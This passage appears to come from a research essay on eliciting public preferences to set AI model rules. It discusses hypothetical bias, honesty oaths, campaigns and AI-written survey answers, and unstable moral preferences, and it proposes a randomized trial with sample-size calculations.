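Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, pooled earlier studies and found that making answers count toward a real decision was one of several methods that reduced the bias, although scripts that only tell people their answers count have often had small effects. Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019), in *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, warn that this method can require deception when researchers can't honestly claim that policymakers will use a survey. An AI company controls the decision, so it can make the claim true.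 If it only plans to study the answers, it has to say so and accept that some people will take less care. But a real promise also gives strategic respondents something to gain by misstating their views.

### What to ask and how to count it

The safest question is a yes-or-no question about one proposal that applies to every user, and it mentions the downside. An example is "Should the model refuse to answer whenever it is unsure, even if it then refuses some questions it would have answered correctly?" Under the conditions Carson and Groves describe, the best answer to such a question is an honest one. The drawbacks are that each vote provides little information and whoever writes the proposals has a lot of power. Letting participants suggest proposals first would spread some of that power.

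To learn more from fewer questions, some researchers use software that picks each question based on a person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people whose moral preferences changed partway through. When the change was drastic and the cases had many features, adaptive questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the software still relied on the early answers. Adaptive questions helped when answers were only slightly noisy. For a public vote, using a fixed set of questions in random order also prevents anyone from steering what comes next.

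Before anyone votes, the company should announce how it will count the answers. Medians work well for answers on a single scale, and separate majority votes work well for issues that don't depend on one another, because both methods leave people little to gain by exaggerating. Both ignore how strongly a minority feels, so the company may need to protect some minority interests through the limits it keeps outside the vote. The company promises less if it adopts only the results that reach a set level of support, but setting that level high gives people a reason to trade votes.

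### Secret ballots, discussion and replies

The final ballot should be secret even if the discussion is open, because people may give a more admirable answer when others will hear it, as they did in the Bonn experiment. Secrecy makes a vote harder for outsiders to check, but publishing the anonymised votes would deal with that. It also means voters don't have to justify themselves, and inviting them to give reasons separately would help.

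Discussion before the vote helps people who haven't yet formed a view. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should receive a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. No one argued against them, so having to explain a choice may be enough to change it. But discussion is expensive, gives confident speakers more influence and gives lobbyists a chance to sway participants. If participants vote before and after the discussion, the company can at least see what changed.

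Finally, the company should promise to answer every recommendation by a set date. In each reply, it should say whether it adopted, changed or rejected the recommendation, give the reason and the final wording, and report whether the model follows that wording. Participants can react angrily when an organiser drops or weakens their proposals, as happened with the French climate convention. Detailed replies take a lot of staff time, so the company may want to cap the number of recommendations. A cap makes participants set priorities, but it also encourages them to vote tactically against rival proposals.

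### Warnings and oaths

A company that can't offer people any influence can still try to get them to answer as if they had some. One way is to use a cheap talk script, which warns them about hypothetical bias. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) combined 67 studies and found that these scripts lowered the amounts people said they would pay by about 20% on average. The scripts worked better for public goods and where the bias was larger, so some may have seemed to fail because the surveys had little bias to remove.

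The effect of a warning can wear off quickly. Howard and colleagues gave an online survey to 1,209 people in Ohio, who ranked programmes to reduce harmful algae in Lake Erie. A 322-word warning cut what people would pay by about half overall. But it made them more sensitive to price only in the early choices, and by the end of five choices they resembled people who had read no warning. Howard and colleagues found the same fading in data from another team's face-to-face experiment. They also tried "honesty priming", in which people looked for synonyms of words such as "honest" and "sincere" before the survey, and found no significant effect. A warning at the start of a vote on dozens of AI rules would probably do little for the later ones, even if the company knew in which direction the answers were biased.

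Another method is to ask people how sure they are of each answer. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) explains that researchers can then choose a cutoff, for example by counting a yes only if the person is at least 8 out of 10 sure. This assumes that unsure people say yes too often, which may not be true for questions about AI rules. The ratings would still show which votes were close calls.

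In *Referenda under Oath* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2016), 240 people in Paris voted in groups of five on whether each member would pay €11 to "adopt" a dolphin through the wildlife charity WWF. Before the voting, the researchers invited half of them to sign an oath to tell the truth, and nearly all did. Everyone voted five times before learning any results.

| Version | Yes votes without the oath | Yes votes with the oath |
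|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical payment | 61% | 49% |
| Real payment | 22% | 15% |

With the oath, support in the hypothetical votes fell from 61% to 49%, which closed about 30% of the gap with the ordinary real votes, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Support also fell in the real votes, again not significantly, and the two sworn groups still differed by 34 percentage points. The oath may therefore have made people more reluctant to say yes in general, as well as more truthful.

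Any effect came from people who gave the same answer all five times. Their hypothetical support fell from 68% to 50% (p = 0.092), while it stayed at 48% among people whose answers varied. Jacquemet and colleagues point out that asking people for the truth is futile when they don't yet know it. Many people voting on AI rules may not yet know what they think.

Researchers can measure lying more directly when there is a right answer. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) asked 1,366 online workers to flip a coin ten times and paid them 10 cents for each head they reported. Clicking "yes" to an oath beforehand cut the share who claimed ten heads from 17.8% to 12.9%, and workers spent almost 30 seconds longer on the survey. But about 40% of workers both with and without the oath reported their flips too quickly to have made them,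 so the oath reduced big lies but didn't get careless people to do the task.

The wording of an honesty oath affects whether it works. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who could cheat on taxes in an online game (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*). Ten of the oaths worked, raising the share of income that people declared by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one named the exact behaviour that the task required, according to IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average reduction in dishonesty across several countries (about an eighth of a standard deviation), but in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty.

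The most relevant result for ratings of AI rules may come from *The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2013), a survey in Sweden and China. People who read an oath script gave fewer answers of zero and fewer extremely high amounts. A company could try an oath that names the behaviour it wants, such as "I will rate each rule by how I want the model to behave, whatever I expect others to say." This would cost almost nothing, but nobody has shown that it would work on questions of value, and a determined campaigner would agree to the oath and ignore it.

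### Campaigns, bots and answers written by AI

People who use AI to fill in a survey to get paid don't care about the result. Organised campaigners do, so promising that the result will be binding makes their effort more worthwhile. A company therefore has to prepare for both groups.

Where a process recruits people greatly affects how many of them write their answers with a language model. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026), and used signs such as pasted text to spot these answers. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no use, but that drop could be chance because suspected use there was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered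 the quality of the data.

Xu and Malkin note that participants in scientific surveys get only their payment, whereas people answering political or product surveys may see their opinions change something. Credibly promising people influence might therefore encourage them to write their own answers, though the experiment didn't test this.

AI agents that complete a whole survey in a web browser are a harder problem. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants, but browser agents were not yet widely available. When they tested some, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Asking respondents whether they are AI is therefore worthwhile, but an operator who wants to cheat can instruct an agent to lie.

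By September 2026, detection of AI agents in online surveys was still weak. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods could identify answers written entirely by a language model, but did little better than chance on surveys completed by agents. A new method that looks for behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, the method would still rate a real person as more suspicious than an agent about one time in four, so a company that deleted every suspicious answer would delete many real people's answers.

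Choosing participants by lot protects against organized campaigns better than screening an open vote does. Suppose 1,000 people vote in an open online poll and reject a rule by 520 to 480. A campaign could reverse the result by adding 41 yes votes. If the company instead draws 1,000 people from 250 million adults, the expected number of participants from a campaign with 50,000 members is 0.2. If the campaign's members always accept an invitation and only one in ten other people do, that number rises to only two.

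Selection by lot is slower and more expensive because the company has to find people, confirm their identity and persuade them to take part. The sample still won't mirror the public if some groups decline more often, and it may include few of the people a rule affects most. Those chosen can also let an AI answer for them, unless they vote in person or on a live video call.

An open process lets anyone take part, including people with rare knowledge or an unusual problem. A company could let anyone propose rules and arguments, and have a random sample of people vote on them. It should judge submissions by their content rather than their number, because a campaign can use language models to produce thousands of versions of one argument. The sample may still ignore what the public sends in, as the members of the French climate convention largely did.

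### When people disagree with themselves

Even a real person answering honestly may give a different answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their number of dependents. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

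The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second, people almost always stuck to their choice when one patient had a clear advantage. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Two answers from the same person differ more often than these figures suggest. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Allowing for differences between participants, two answers to the same controversial pair would differ about one time in five.

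A company might survey people, promise to make the result binding, and then survey them again. Even if a fifth of participants change their answers on a controversial rule, the promise may have had no effect, because people sometimes change their answers when nothing else has changed. The company needs to measure how often this happens (the noise baseline), which it can do by asking a comparison group the same question twice without making any new promise.

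Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the instability. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. They may have been torn or indifferent. A binding promise might make such people think longer without making them more consistent.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. The samples were small, and the researchers excluded 30 of the 82 people who joined the second study because they answered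 too few questions. Participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers suggest that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

### A trial without deception

A company could test the effect of influence directly without misleading anyone. Suppose the company is considering a rule that its model must refuse to answer whenever the model is unsure, and would accept either result. It picks participants at random, randomly assigns them to four groups and has them vote in secret, without discussion.

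Everyone reads the same instructions, which say that after the voting, someone from outside the company will draw one of ten balls from a drum, live on video. If the ball is green, the company will carry out the group's majority decision for six months. If it is white, the current policy will stay. The groups differ only in how many of their ten balls are green: none, one, five or nine, which gives their majority decision a 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being carried out. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the group with no influence sees the same words and the same drum as the others.

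The groups can't all decide a single policy, because their chances add up to 150% and two groups that both drew green balls might disagree. The company can keep all its promises by dividing some of its users at random into four equal sets and applying each group's decision to one set.

Participants read only about their own group's odds, so it is harder for them to guess what the researchers hope to find. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* reviews how much people distort their behaviour to please researchers, and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

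A yes/no vote gives people little reason to be strategic, so the trial needs a second question that does. Participants could rate how readily the model should offer opposing political views, from 0 to 10. Half of each group would learn that the company will use the average answer, which rewards exaggeration, and the other half that it will use the median, which mostly doesn't. Each half's result would apply to half of the group's users, with a draw at the same odds.

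Two weeks later, everyone would answer both questions again, knowing that these answers are only for research. The draws would come afterward, so that the results can't influence the second answers. Nothing would have changed between the two rounds for the group with no green balls, so any shift in its members' answers would serve as the noise baseline.

The table shows how each outcome could help separate strategic answers from expressive ones. Before the trial, a separate sample of people would choose the answer to each question that makes a person look better, labeled the "admirable answer" in the table.

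| Outcome | If people answer strategically | If people answer expressively |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the rule | Little change between 10% and 90% | Support for the admirable answer falls as the chance rises |
| Exaggeration (answers of 0 or 10) | More common once the vote can count, mainly when the company uses the average | Less common as the chance rises, under both the average and the median |
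| Effort (time and optional pages read) | More people read about how the company counts answers | More people read about the rule's effects as the chance rises |
| Reasons given afterwards | More mention how others will vote | Fewer mention anger, loyalty or principle as the chance rises |
| Repeat consistency | Extreme answers from the high-chance groups become more moderate | Answers from the high-chance groups move towards the admirable one |

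No single row would be conclusive. People may hide a strategic motive when asked for reasons, and someone who spends longer on a question could be thinking about the rule or planning a strategic answer. The exaggeration test is the most informative, because someone who only wants to express a feeling has no reason to care whether the company uses the average or the median. Careless respondents should differ from both strategic and expressive ones by answering quickly and changing their repeat answers in every direction.

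After voting, participants should also say how likely they thought the company was to carry out the result. If the 90% group doubted the promise, similar votes in all four groups would not show whether believing the result is binding changes how people vote.

The trial varies the group's power more than each member's. In an evenly split group of 385, one vote decides the result about 4% of the time, and far less often if one side is clearly ahead. People who calculate their own influence might therefore barely respond to the number of green balls. Testing individual influence would take many more groups, each much smaller.

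### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the change the company wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares voting yes in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a change from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

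| Change in support | People per group | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | About 385 | About 1,540 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 | About 6,240 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The smaller trial would need only about 1,500 people, compared with the roughly 1,000 who took part in Collective Constitutional AI, but that number leaves little room for complications. The trial would need about 515 people per group if the company compared each of the other three groups with the 0% group and used a stricter test to offset the added risk of false alarms.

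Unstable answers increase the required sample size further. If each person gives something other than their usual answer 13% of the time, as in the kidney study, a 10-point change in people's usual answers changes the votes by only 7.4 points. Detecting that takes about 710 people per group, even without the stricter test.

The exaggeration test needs the larger trial. Within each group, the company averages the answers of one half and takes the median for the other, and the test measures whether the effect of influence differs between the halves. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 10-point effect, or roughly 1,540 per group.

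The larger trial would also make a finding of no effect more useful. With 385 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, so even if measured support were equal at 0% and 90% odds, there could still be an effect large enough to reverse a close vote. With 1,560 people per group, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points.
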